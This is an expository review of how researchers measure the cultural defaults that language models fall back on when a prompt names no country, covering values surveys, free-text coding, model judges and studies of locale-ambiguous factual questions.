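# Measuring implicit cultural defaults in open-ended language model generation

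## What is a cultural default, and what do surveys of models report?

A cultural default is what a language model assumes or recommends about place, customs or values when the prompt names no culture. People who ask language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, for stories, speeches or advice seldom mention which country they live in or whose customs they follow, so the model's output relies on defaults. Since the early 2020s, researchers have studied these defaults mostly by giving models questionnaires that social scientists wrote for people. More recently, they have also studied open-ended generation, in which a model writes text without fixed answer options.

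Suppose a user types "Help me plan my wedding." This is an unmarked prompt because it gives no country, nationality or other cultural cue. A reply might put the budget in dollars and remind the couple to collect a marriage licence from the county clerk, which assumes a place. It might mention bridesmaids, a white dress and a first dance, which are cultural references. It might also tell the couple to settle the guest list between themselves and be firm with their parents, which recommends a norm.

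The three layers can vary independently. A model could price everything in rupees, add a henna night, and still tell the couple to put their own wishes first. Or it could keep the white dress but advise them to consult the elders on both sides before fixing a date, as many couples in Lagos or Manila would. Counting cultural markers (the names, foods, places and customs that tie a text to a particular culture) therefore measures the references but provides very little information about the norms.

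In linguistics, the unmarked category of a pair is the default and needs no signal, while speakers have to name the marked one, as in "a wedding" and "an Indian wedding". *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) applies markedness to cultures, and treats whatever a system produces for an English prompt that names no country as the unmarked case. The unmarked case need not be the same culture for every subject. *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026) compared the metaphors that models produced when no culture was named with those they produced for particular countries. For time, death and freedom, the unmarked metaphors were closer in meaning to the American ones than to those of other cultures, but this was not consistent across all the concepts tested.

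### Default, knowledge and adaptation

A model's cultural default is the culture its answers reflect when the user does not state a country. This is different from cultural knowledge, which can be tested by asking the model how guests at a Japanese wedding give money. It is also different from adaptation, which is how the model changes a wedding plan when told that the user is Japanese. A model can do well on both and still have a default that favors some cultures over others.

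Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, separated these with a benchmark of 9,261 everyday scenarios from 75 countries. In one, a guest hands the host a wrapped present at a birthday party, and the model has to advise the host what to do. The documented norm for Indonesia is to put the present aside and open it later. With no country in the prompt, 40 to 52% of the free-text advice from three open-weight models matched the documented norm of the country behind the scenario. Naming the country raised this to 58–75%. With no country named, the advice matched the norms of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States more often than those of other countries, by 22 to 26 percentage points. Naming the country cut that gap to 7 to 9 points.

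The same models, given the country and two options, picked the documented behaviour 76 to 87% of the time. Arif and colleagues conclude that models choose the right norm far more often than they produce it. Some of that difference comes from the format, since guessing scores 50% on a two-option question and much less in free text, but the difference is still large enough to take seriously.

Researchers can use questionnaires to draw the same distinctions. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 survey questions to four models in several framings: naming no country, stating the user's country, telling the model to answer as a person from that country, and asking it to predict how such a person would answer. They measured how far each framing moved the answer towards the real national distribution, on a scale from 0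 to 1. For GPT-5.4, stating the user's country closed the distance by 0.007, role-play by 0.031 and prediction by 0.073. So GPT-5.4 had more information about national opinion than it used when told the user's country. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the three figures were almost the same (0.018, 0.019 and 0.019). A small shift is not clearly a fault, because a user in Amman who asks about abortion may not want the average Jordanian's opinion. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether a model should supply it.

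### How the survey method works

Studies usually compare language models against human responses to the World Values Survey (WVS), which has run waves of interviews in over 120 countries since 1981, according to the Center for Political Studies' page *World Values Survey*. An eighth wave began in January 2024, but studies of models still mostly use the seventh, for which GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* lists 97,220 respondents in 66 countries and territories. Researchers often merge the WVS with its European sister survey to cover more countries.

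Most later work copies the procedure in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2024). For example, World Values Survey interviewers ask whether most people can be trusted or whether one needs to be very careful. Tao and colleagues gave the model the same choice as options A and B, told it to reply with only the letter, and put this sentence before the question: "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question." The sentence names no nationality, so the reply counts as a default. They repeated each question with nine other wordings of this sentence, such as "a typical person" and "a world citizen", and set the sampling temperature to zero, which makes a model return its most likely answer.

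The researchers then converted the model's answers into a position on the Inglehart–Welzel map, a chart on which every surveyed country has a point. For each item, they subtracted the human average from the model's answer and divided by the human standard deviation. Next, they applied item weights from a principal component analysis of the human data, a technique that compresses many correlated answers into a few scores. The two resulting scores are the model's coordinates on the map. The straight-line distance from the model's point to a country's point measures how badly the model fits that country.

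Ten items feed the map. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) reproduces the division between its axes, five items to each:

| Item | Answer format | Answer that moves a respondent towards the second pole |
|---|---|---|
| **Survival versus self-expression** | | |
| Happiness | 1 to 4 | Happy |
| Trust in people | Two options | Most people can be trusted |
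| Signing a petition | Have done, might do, would never do | Have done |
| Homosexuality | 1 to 10, never to always justifiable | Justifiable |
| National goals | Two from a list of four | More say for the people, free speech |
| **Traditional versus secular-rational** | | |
| Importance of God | 1 to 10 | Unimportant |
| Abortion | 1 to 10, never to always justifiable | Justifiable |
| National pride | 1 to 4 | Less proud |
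| Greater respect for authority | Good, don't mind, bad | Bad |
| Qualities children should learn | Up to five from a list | Independence and perseverance over faith and obedience |

The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) briefly describes both axes. The traditional–secular axis tracks how much religious doctrine matters in a society, and the survival–self-expression axis tracks how free people are of obligations to kin when they plan their lives. The second description is close to the wedding example, but none of the ten survey items is about who should decide on a marriage. Such attitudes are inferred from answers about petitions, trust and happiness, because the answers are correlated in human populations. The map is a coarse summary even for people, since the two axes account for 39% of the variation in the answers in Tao and colleagues' reconstruction.

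Two other frameworks recur. The Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede scored countries on what are now six dimensions. The most important for advice is individualism–collectivism, which measures how far people put their own choices ahead of the claims of family and group. As *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025) explains, researchers give a model Hofstede's questionnaire, compute its score on each dimension and compare that with the published country scores. Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values describes individuals rather than countries, using values such as tradition, humility and benevolence. Respondents to his Portrait Value Questionnaire read a one- or two-sentence description of a fictional person and say how much that person is like them.

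### What the surveys have found

Tao and colleagues compared five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, with 107 countries and territories on a map of cultural values. All five models fell near the English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was closest to Finland (0.20 map units away) and Andorra (0.21), and furthest from Jordan (4.10), Libya (4.00) and Ghana (3.95). The models scored similarly on self-expression but varied on the traditional-secular axis. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o were on the secular side, GPT-4-turbo was on the traditional side, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 were near the world average. Tao and colleagues could not separate the effects of possible causes such as English prompts, the training text and the developers' values.

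Those models are old, but the broad result has held up. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the exercise with twelve mostly small models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Ten gave enough answers to be placed on the map, and all ten fell in the self-expression half, including three sizes of the Chinese model Qwen2.5. The other two refused some of the questions that most separate countries. Llama 3.1-8B did not rate homosexuality or abortion, and AceGPT-7B, a model for Arabic speakers, did not answer the question on national pride.

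Nguyen and Ahmad also checked how stable the positions are. They reworded the instructions in a neutral, a friendly and a combative tone, reran the questions with different random seeds, and compared the resulting noise with the spread between models. Noise exceeded the spread in 49 of 117 model–question pairs. A change of tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 map units, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.1. Where noise exceeds the spread between models, a researcher cannot reliably tell one model from the rest on that question. This does not mean the researcher would confuse GPT-4o's position with Jordan's, which is four units away. The measurements look reliable enough to place a model in one half of the map, but not to identify its nearest country.

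In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight Google model, to answer as a typical human. Its answers fell in the Catholic European zone of the map, whereas Tao and colleagues' results had fallen in Protestant Europe and the English-speaking world. Given the different model, the different prompt and noise of the size that Nguyen and Ahmad report, this difference is not worth explaining. The model's simulated respondents also varied much less than real ones do, which a single point on the map cannot show. When the researchers asked the model to answer as the average person of a named country, its answers moved only part of the way towards that country.

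Larger and newer models can place named countries accurately on the map. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) asked GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6-Plus, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash to estimate how a population would divide over the answer options. On the paper's scale, which is tighter than that of Tao and colleagues, the average country sits 0.40 units from the centre of the map. When the prompt named a country, the estimates came within 0.15 to 0.24 units of its latest surveyed position. When the prompt said only "a population of adults", they missed the 40 countries by 0.49 to 0.62 units on average, a larger error than placing every country at the centre would have produced. Even with the country named, every model except Gemini still placed countries further towards self-expression than the survey does.

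*The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compared eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, with six countries on Hofstede's cultural dimensions. The models' unprompted answers were closest to the United States, with a total distance of 1,028 points across all models and dimensions. Iran came next at 1,129, followed by India (1,276) and France (1,310), while Japan and China were furthest at about 1,676 each. Because Iran and India ranked closer than France, "American" describes this result better than "Western" does.

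All these studies compare a model with national averages. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek with individuals: the 50,116 respondents to the 2023–24 round of the European Social Survey, which covers 29 European countries and Israel. They gave the models no role to play, asked each of 47 questions on values and opinions 20 times, and took the commonest answer. For one person and one question,

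agreement = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| ÷ number of answer options,

and the average over the questions that all ten models answered is that person's alignment with the model. Swedes came out closest to the models and Bulgarians furthest away. The gap between them was 0.09, or nearly one step on a ten-option question. No single social division within the sample produced a gap as wide, but several pointed the same way. Richer, better educated and less religious people agreed more with the models, and Muslims agreed least of all the groups in the study. Adjusting for the social make-up of each country left the differences between countries almost unchanged.

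The absolute scores deserve more caution than the rankings. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average alignment, 0.745, but it was also one of two models that tended to choose the middle of the scale, which is never very far from anyone's answer. Wightman and colleagues chose the European survey partly because training data probably includes the WVS questions and their published results. The European survey has run since 2002, so using it reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. The sample also covers only Europeans and Israelis, so it cannot show how closely the same models match people in Ghana or Jordan, where Tao and colleagues found the largest distances.

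Together, the surveys suggest that when most models are asked to choose an answer and no country is named, they choose as people in secular, self-expressive and well-off populations tend to. The surveys don't show what the same models do when asked to write about a wedding. People mostly bring models tasks, such as drafting a speech or settling a quarrel with a mother-in-law, and rarely ask them to rate a statement from 1 to 10. There is evidence that people's answers to values surveys correlate with their behaviour, but Tao and colleagues warn against assuming the same of models and call for tests on longer pieces of writing. Survey scores may predict a model's prose quite well, but testing this requires a way to measure the prose.

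## How is free text turned into a measure of cultural values?

Researchers can place a questionnaire answer directly on a map of values because it is already a letter or a number, but they have to convert free text, such as a page of wedding advice, into a score first. Measuring values from free text involves six steps, each of which can change the result: writing prompts, choosing which cultural cues to include, collecting many answers, coding the text, combining the codes into a score, and comparing the score with a reference.

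In a hypothetical study, a researcher wants to know whether a model has a Western default. She sends it the prompt "My parents and I disagree about my wedding. What should I do?" 100 times and records whose wishes each answer puts first. Of the 100 answers, 70 put the individual's wishes first.

### Prompts and cues

A prompt's wording can affect the answer. "My wedding" treats the event as one person's own, while "our family's wedding" might draw more advice to consult the elders. The topic matters too, since a model that sides with the couple about a wedding may side with the boss in a dispute at work. Researchers therefore need several topics and several wordings of each.

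Some prompts don't produce usable text. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MAKIEVAL*, prompted models in 13 languages and found that Mistral-7B often replied in English whatever the language of the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B replied in Chinese up to 80% of the time. Adding an instruction to answer in the right language solved this. The researchers also tried Hausa and Yoruba, but dropped both because the open-weight models often wrote text that had nothing to do with the prompt. Dropping them was reasonable, but the results leave out speakers whom the models serve worst.

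Researchers also have to choose how much a prompt reveals about the user's background. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) uses six versions of each conversation, from one with no information about that background, through hints, to one in which the user states it. Only the version without cues measures a default, since the others measure adaptation. Even that version is not entirely free of cues, because any prompt has to be in some language.

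Researchers often use names to hint at a person's background without stating it, but models don't recognise all names equally well. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), a study of résumés, four models guessed candidates' ethnicity from the name alone. They identified Arab names in 93.5% of answers and Black names in 45.8%. If a model treats these two groups differently, part of the difference may arise because it recognises Black names less often. When the models saw the full candidate record, they identified White candidates in only 7.7% of answers and usually replied that they could not tell. The White versions therefore worked much like prompts that give no hint of ethnicity.

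*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) picks first names from North Carolina voter records, generally requiring that 90% of people with a name share a gender and ethnicity. Such names are strong signals of gender and ethnicity in North Carolina, but a model may not have learned the association. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares names with dialect, earlier chat messages and explicit labels, and finds that the conclusions depend on the cue. A result obtained with names may therefore not hold for users who state their country.

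### How many answers are enough?

Models normally choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different advice. For a share *p* of *n* independent answers, the usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n).

With 70 of 100 answers, the estimate is 0.70 ± 0.09, or about 61 to 79%. Four hundred answers would halve the margin of error. Setting the temperature to zero, as Tao and colleagues did in their survey work, makes the answers repeatable but hides how evenly they would otherwise be split. A model whose answers would favour the couple 51% of the time could look the same as one whose answers would favour them 99% of the time.

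The interval also applies only to that one wording. Suppose the researcher had instead collected ten answers to each of ten wordings, and answers to the same wording had a correlation of 0.3. Statisticians divide the sample size of 100 by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3, or 3.7, which leaves the equivalent of about 27 independent answers. The interval then runs from about 53 to 87%. This wider interval better reflects the uncertainty if she wants to describe wedding advice in general.

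*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) had the same problem in testing whether models judge identical war scenarios differently after two countries swap roles. Its 5,600 pairs of prompts came from only 61 templates, so it computed its intervals by repeatedly resampling whole templates rather than treating every pair as independent.

### Ways of coding the text

Value coding means assigning value labels or scores to passages by stated rules, and the results can depend heavily on those rules. For example, many replies to the wedding prompt would advise the user to listen to the parents first and then decide as a couple. The number of replies coded as putting the individual's wish first might be 70 if the rule includes such advice, but 45 if it requires an explicit statement that the couple's wish should take priority.

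Researchers code free text in four main ways. They count cultural markers, ask people from the culture to rate the text, have a language model score it, or map the answer to a survey option.

*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) tested the last of these. A model wrote a free answer to a survey question, then picked the option that best fitted its own text. The study compared this with seven other methods, using ten open-weight models and political surveys from the United States and Germany. When the researchers reordered or relabelled the options, the larger models' answers agreed at 0.76, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Reading the choice from the probabilities of the model's first word fragment gave only 0.27.

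So mapping from free text can be quite stable. But Ahnert and colleagues simulated particular voters rather than measuring what the models themselves recommend. The second step also forces every answer into an option, even an answer like "It depends on who is paying", which doesn't correspond to any point on a scale from 1 to 10.

A related method labels text with values from a list. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025), a model matches each value found in a long answer to the closest of 301 listed values. A value missing from the list still gets the nearest label, so some researchers derive their categories from human-written essays instead.

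### MAKIEval: counting cultural entities

Zhao and colleagues counted cultural markers automatically. They tested seven models in 13 languages on texts about 19 countries or regions, covering six topics: food, drinks, clothing, books, music and transport. A typical prompt asks for about 50 words on a person having dinner. One version names no culture, a second says where the person is from, and a third gives the person a name common in that country. Each model answered each of 1,716 prompts 500 times, which makes about 6 million texts, although the paper reports 85.8 million.

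GPT-4o-mini extracts the relevant items from each text and labels how specific they are, for example distinguishing a dish (Kung Pao chicken) from a type of dish (stir-fry). A program then looks up each item in Wikidata, a public database in which every entry has one identification number and names in many languages. *To Kill a Mockingbird* and its German title, *Wer die Nachtigall stört*, lead to the same number, so the researchers can compare texts across languages without translating them.

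Some words match several entries, such as "lemon", which can be a fruit or a film. The program follows each entry's links to broader categories and keeps one that leads to the right topic, such as food. The entry also lists a country of origin.

Four metrics follow:

- **Granularity** is how specific the items are on average.
- **Diversity** is the number of different items.
- **Cultural specificity** is the share of items that come from the country in question.
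- **Consensus** is the overlap between two languages, computed as the number of items they share divided by the number of different items in both together.

The slides for a talk on *MAKIEVAL* (2025) give a small example, in which a model writes three texts in each language about an American reading a favourite book:

| | English | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | *To Kill a Mockingbird* (twice), *The Great Gatsby* | *To Kill a Mockingbird*, *The Old Man and the Sea*, *The Hobbit* | *In Search of Lost Time*, *Pride and Prejudice*, "science fiction novel" |
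| Diversity | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Granularity | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cultural specificity | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |

English and German share one book out of four different ones, so their consensus is 0.25.

In the full results, granularity depended mostly on the language of the prompt and hardly at all on the country named. Most models gave more specific items in response to Chinese prompts than to English or Turkish ones. The number of different items ranged from a handful to over a hundred. At the low end, 499 of 500 English texts about an American reader mentioned *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Prompts in a country's own language produced slightly more variety on average (26.5 different items against 23.6), with many exceptions.

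When the prompt named no country, Llama 3.1-8B tended to choose items from countries where the prompt's language is spoken, though Chinese, Italian and American items also appeared in other languages. Naming the country usually raised specificity, most of all in English. Average consensus between languages ranged from 0.11 for Mistral-7B to 0.21 for Llama 3.3-70B, which means that a model asked the same thing in two languages names mostly different items. A default measured in English may therefore not hold in Turkish.

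The method depends on Wikidata, a volunteer-maintained database that can be incomplete or wrong. The researchers found that such gaps and errors were rare and had little effect on their overall results. Even so, if volunteers have documented French dishes more fully than Nigerian ones, the method will undercount Nigerian references. A higher score is also not always better, because a novelist may want variety, while someone looking up a fact wants the same answer in every language.

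Zhao and colleagues say their method is not designed to measure values, so it covers a text's cultural references but not the norms the text recommends.

### What local readers notice

Counting also includes markers that a model uses wrongly. Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cultural Alignment*, asked 19 people from five African communities to rate 199 illustrated stories about living with diabetes. One story presented *umxhentso*, a Xhosa dance, as a food. An entity counter that checked only the word's origin could count this as a Xhosa reference. Other stories had no errors, but the raters found them generic because they had so little local detail.

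*JuICE* (2026) collected similar judgments from 44 native speakers in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. They marked errors in 1,050 stories, ideas and pieces of advice. In one story set in Bangladesh, a character visits a coffee shop, but local readers would expect a roadside tea stall. Coffee shops exist in Bangladesh, so a fact-check would not catch this error.

Human ratings cost time, and raters disagree. In the invented wedding study, suppose two coders read the same 100 answers. Both say "yes, the individual's wish comes first" on 60 and both say no on 25. On the other 15, the first coder alone says yes to 10 and the second alone says yes to 5. They agree on 85%, but two people who answered at random would also agree quite often if both said yes most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

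kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

The first coder says yes to 70 of the 100 answers and the second to 65. By chance, both would say yes on 0.70 × 0.65 = 45.5% of answers and both no on 0.30 × 0.35 = 10.5%, for a total of 56%. The coders actually agree on 85%, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.56) ÷ (1 − 0.56), or about 0.66. By a common convention this is "substantial" agreement, yet the headline figure still differs by five percentage points depending on the coder.

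Correcting for chance agreement can matter far more than it does here. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) compared a model judge with one human rater on 1,238 responses. On two of the four criteria, the judge and the rater gave identical scores about 60% of the time, but weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was only about 0.1. The rater gave almost every response zero on these criteria, with averages of 0.05, while the judge's averages were above 0.5. On a third criterion kappa was 0.83, so a single overall agreement figure would have hidden both results.

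Raters can broadly agree about a set of texts and still have a low agreement coefficient, because small disagreements lower it sharply when scores barely vary. In Ochieng and colleagues' study, the coefficient was 0.81 for stories in Hausa and 0.33 for stories in Xichangana, a language spoken in Mozambique. The Xichangana raters all thought the stories were poor, giving them an average of 24.5 out of 100, and differed mainly over how poor.

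### Can a model replace the human raters?

Most large studies use model judges because they collect too many answers for people to read. Tests comparing these judges with human raters have produced mixed results. *CURE* (2025) had three trained annotators rate 400 responses and found that their ratings correlated with its judge's at 0.72 to 0.81, close to the agreement among the annotators. *DIWALI* (2025), which adapted texts for Indian readers, found that two small model judges gave higher scores for cultural relevance than five human raters did.

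The study by Ochieng and colleagues is more informative because it gave five newer judges the same scoring scale as raters from the communities concerned:

| Community | Agreement among human raters | Correlation of the five judges with the human average |
|---|---|---|
| Luo (Kenya) | 0.60–0.63 | 0.82–0.89 |
| Hausa (Nigeria) | 0.81 | 0.67–0.80 |
| Kikuyu (Kenya) | 0.60–0.63 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Xichangana (Mozambique) | 0.33 | 0.39–0.51 |
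| AmaXhosa (South Africa) | 0.60–0.63 | 0.26–0.40 |

The AmaXhosa raters agreed with one another about as well as the Luo raters did, so human disagreement doesn't explain the pattern. With about four raters and 40 stories per community, the individual figures are rough. Still, a judge that works for Luo stories needs a separate test before anyone uses it on Xhosa ones.

Judges also share errors. All five scored the Xichangana stories 35 to 45 points higher than the human raters did. Developers train most models on overlapping collections of web text, so a second judge may have the same gaps as the first. Studies that validate one judge with another therefore offer only weak evidence that either is accurate.

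*JuICE* suggests that models are better at classifying cultural errors than at noticing them. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.51 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms. The six strongest judges found 38 to 69% of plain factual errors about a culture, but only 19 to 31% of the places where a response left out essential context. When a model sorted errors that annotators had already marked and explained, it agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with one another (kappa of 0.56 against 0.59).

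Judges also have weaknesses unrelated to culture. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites earlier work showing that they favour longer answers, answers in certain positions and their own output, and that they avoid the ends of a scale. They are also inconsistent. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), at least one rating in five differed from the score the same judge gave most often to the same text.

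Compressed scales are a particular problem for measuring values. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that on Brazilian exam essays marked out of 1,000, LLM judges gave the weakest fifth 62 points more than human markers did and the strongest fifth 216 points less. On one of the study's other essay sets, the effect was reversed. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, an audit of personal advice, Jeripity Venkata (2026) set aside one judge's secondary scores because they stayed so close to neutral.

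Suppose a judge rates advice on a five-point scale from collectivist to individualist, but halves every score's distance from the midpoint of 3. In a country where the survey average is 2, a model gives users advice that truly scores 2. The judge records 2.5, so the study wrongly reports that the model is too individualist. In a country where the average is 4, the judge records matching advice as 3.5, and the same error makes the model look too collectivist.

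Telling the judge where the user lives can also bias its scores. "Talk to your mother first" might be scored as deference in advice to an Indian user but as ordinary courtesy in advice to an American. *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) found that judges' ratings of images shifted when the prompt told them to rate as an American or a Chinese person.

Researchers can check whether knowing the country affects the scores by hiding it and scoring the text again. Abboud and colleagues did this for part of their war-scenario data, and the scores changed only slightly. Advice is harder to disguise because details such as rupees and henna nights reveal the country even without its name.

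Averaging many scores removes some of these errors. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared judges with human raters on 300 texts. Correlations for single texts ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness, and they improved substantially when the researchers averaged the scores for each model. A judge may therefore rank models acceptably while mislabelling many individual answers. Averaging does not remove an error that is always in the same direction, such as the 35 to 45 extra points for Xichangana stories.

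### Western compared with whom?

Even if the wedding study has overcome all these problems and 70% is accurate, that figure alone doesn't show a Western default. If people in Chicago gave such advice 72% of the time and people in Mumbai 69%, the model would be close to both. If the figures were 90% and 40%, it would fall between them. The researcher needs to know how people in several places answer the same prompt before treating the model's figure as evidence about culture.

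Survey averages are the easiest reference to obtain, but a country's average answer on obedience in children doesn't show how often its people would tell a bride to overrule her parents. Another option is to compare unmarked answers with the model's answers for named countries. This shows whether the default resembles the model's picture of Americans, which may be inaccurate.

Human raters are a better reference for many purposes, provided researchers report who the raters are. Lee and colleagues asked five American and five Chinese raters to evaluate 626 images of food, fashion and architecture. Ratings were consistent within each group, but the correlation between the two groups' ratings was −0.12, so an average of all ten raters would have represented neither group.

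The six judges in that study rated American images more like the American raters did and Chinese images more like the Chinese raters did. Overall, they appeared closer to the Chinese raters, including the three judges from American developers. Much of this tilt arose because the judges rarely gave a 1 or a 2, so they tended to match whichever group was more lenient. On the disputed Chinese images, that was usually the Chinese group. Some of the tilt remained after Lee and colleagues prompted the judges with different cultural identities, but its direction depended on which images the researchers had chosen.

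A study also needs a baseline for how much answers vary when the culture stays the same. When Abboud and colleagues reworded only the opening sentence of their prompts and kept the same countries, the models' answers still differed considerably. Swapping the countries added 1.24 points on a 15-point scale of unequal treatment. Only that increase can be attributed to the countries. The wedding researcher would need the same comparison before attributing a difference between Chicago and Mumbai to culture.

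## What place does a model assume when the question names none?

Place is the easiest kind of default to measure, because some answers reveal which country the model assumed. If a user asks "What is the emergency phone number?" and the model replies "911", the answer is correct in the United States and Mexico but not in Spain, where the number is 112. Questions like this are locale-ambiguous, meaning that the right answer depends on a country the user has not named. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual knowledge test, identifies a question as locale-ambiguous if people in several countries could ask it and need different answers because local rules differ. Questions about speed limits, tax thresholds and school grading systems all qualify.

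Coding these answers takes little judgment, since a reader can usually tell which country's phone number or currency a reply contains. The choice of baseline still matters a lot.

### Facts that differ by country

Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) built the LocQA test in *Location Not Found* from 44 questions whose answers depend on a location the question doesn't name, on subjects such as currency, the drinking age and the shape of a stop sign. Bilingual annotators translated the questions into 12 languages and looked up the answers for 49 regions, including 20 for Spanish, seven for French and one for Japanese. This produced 2,156 pairs of questions and local answers, but only 528 different prompts, because one Spanish question can have up to 20 local answers.

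The researchers gave the bare questions to 32 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A model judge recorded which local answers each reply offered as correct, and it agreed with human checks in 92% of 80 cases. For each language other than English, they then calculated

global bias = share of replies that include the US answer − share of local answers that match the US answer.

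The expected rate is subtracted because the correct answer can be the same in different countries. LocQA lists 21 as the drinking age in both Indonesia and the United States, so a reply of "21" to a question in Indonesian is not evidence of an American default. On average, the US answer appeared in 50% of replies, against an expected 26%, which gives a global bias of 0.24. Scores ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4.

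This does not mean that models gave American answers instead of local ones a quarter of the time. The metric counts a reply if the US answer appears anywhere in it, even in a list that also contains the right local answer. Mor-Lan and colleagues separated these cases:

| What the reply does | Example | Average share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the US answer to a correct local one | Asked in Korean for a dialling code, lists Korea, the US and Japan | 17.5% |
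| Picks the local option that matches the US | Asked in Spanish for the emergency number, gives only 911 | 8.7% |
| Replaces the local answer with the US one | Asked in French when the constitution was signed, gives the date of the US Constitution | 6.5% |
| Uses the US as a point of comparison | Asked in Spanish about verb forms, compares them with English | 1.4% |

The most common case is mostly harmless to a user in Seoul, who still gets the Korean code. The replacements are more serious but much rarer. Low scores also need careful interpretation, because the judge found no usable answer in 18% of replies, and a model that gives a definite answer less often automatically scores lower.

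The bias varied by subject, from 0.30 for questions about the state and country to 0.07 for leisure and culture and 0.05 for law. The last two categories have only three questions each, so they are weak evidence that models treat those subjects differently. Also, 54% of the legal answers match the American one by coincidence, which leaves less room for a high score.

A second metric compares countries that share a language:

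regional bias = a country's share of the matches in the model's replies ÷ its share of the matches in the answer key.

A value above 1 means the model favours the country. In Spanish, models favoured the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina over Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In French, they favoured France over Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Scores rose by about 0.19 for each tenfold increase in the number of speakers. This accounts for 41% of the variation between places, so the number of speakers matters a lot but does not fully determine the order. Guessing a populous country is reasonable if the language is the only clue, but it gives Hondurans the wrong answer almost every time theirs differs from Mexico's.

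### Does the model mention the United States or assume it?

*Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) used a stricter measure than LocQA. It recorded which country's rules each answer mainly relied on, and put answers that compared several countries in a separate category. Seven models responded to 60 short phrases, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", each in English and Mandarin Chinese and under three sets of instructions. A bilingual annotator labelled all 2,520 answers by hand, and a second coder relabelled 150 of them with substantial agreement (kappa of 0.78).

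With no added instructions, the answers divided as follows, in percent:

| Prompt language | Model developers | US rules | Chinese rules | Several countries | No particular country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | American | 29 | 0 | 35 | 35 |
| English | Chinese | 16 | 8 | 61 | 13 |
| Chinese | American | 1 | 43 | 8 | 49 |
| Chinese | Chinese | 1 | 62 | 19 | 18 |

Regardless of developer, models almost never relied on US rules when the prompt was in Chinese. Most answers to English prompts did not commit to one country. When Wang and Suresh told the models to give a single answer, 75% of the English answers used US rules and 53% of the Chinese answers used China's.

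These results seem to conflict with LocQA, where American answers appeared even outside English. Differences in how the studies count answers probably explain much of this. A Chinese answer that lists the American rule beside the Chinese one would raise LocQA's global bias but would not count as relying on US rules. Chinese is also only one of the 11 languages in LocQA's average. Together, the studies suggest that models often mention the United States in languages other than English but assume it much less often.

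Test questions cannot show how often this affects ordinary users, so *WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) took real English questions from chatbot logs and checked whether replies defaulted to American laws, institutions or norms without a cue. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in about 9% of replies. With web search, the overall rate was 13%, although Gemini's rate fell. The rate is probably higher among questions whose answer depends on the country, because many real questions, such as which foods are high in protein, have much the same answer everywhere.

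### Which countries do models use as examples?

The questions so far have factual answers. In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) asked about culture more broadly. Their dataset, CROQ (Culture-Related Open Questions), divides culture into 66 subtopics, from etiquette and dance to trade. GPT-5.1 drafted 20 questions for each, and the researchers removed repetitions and references to places. Translating the 1,320 questions into 24 languages gave 31,680 in total.

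A typical prompt reads, "What values shape family life in region/place? Be brief. Choose yourself the place." A second model extracted up to five places from each answer, with 98% accuracy on the 264 answers that the researchers checked. These prompts name no culture but tell the model to choose a place, so they measure which country it picks as an example.

Eight models mostly chose countries where the prompt's language is official. Command-R did so in 43% of its answers and GPT-4o-mini in 78%. The share also varied by language, from 31% in English to 83% in Assamese. Models named more countries in languages with more text on the web, averaging 157 in English and 38 in Amharic.

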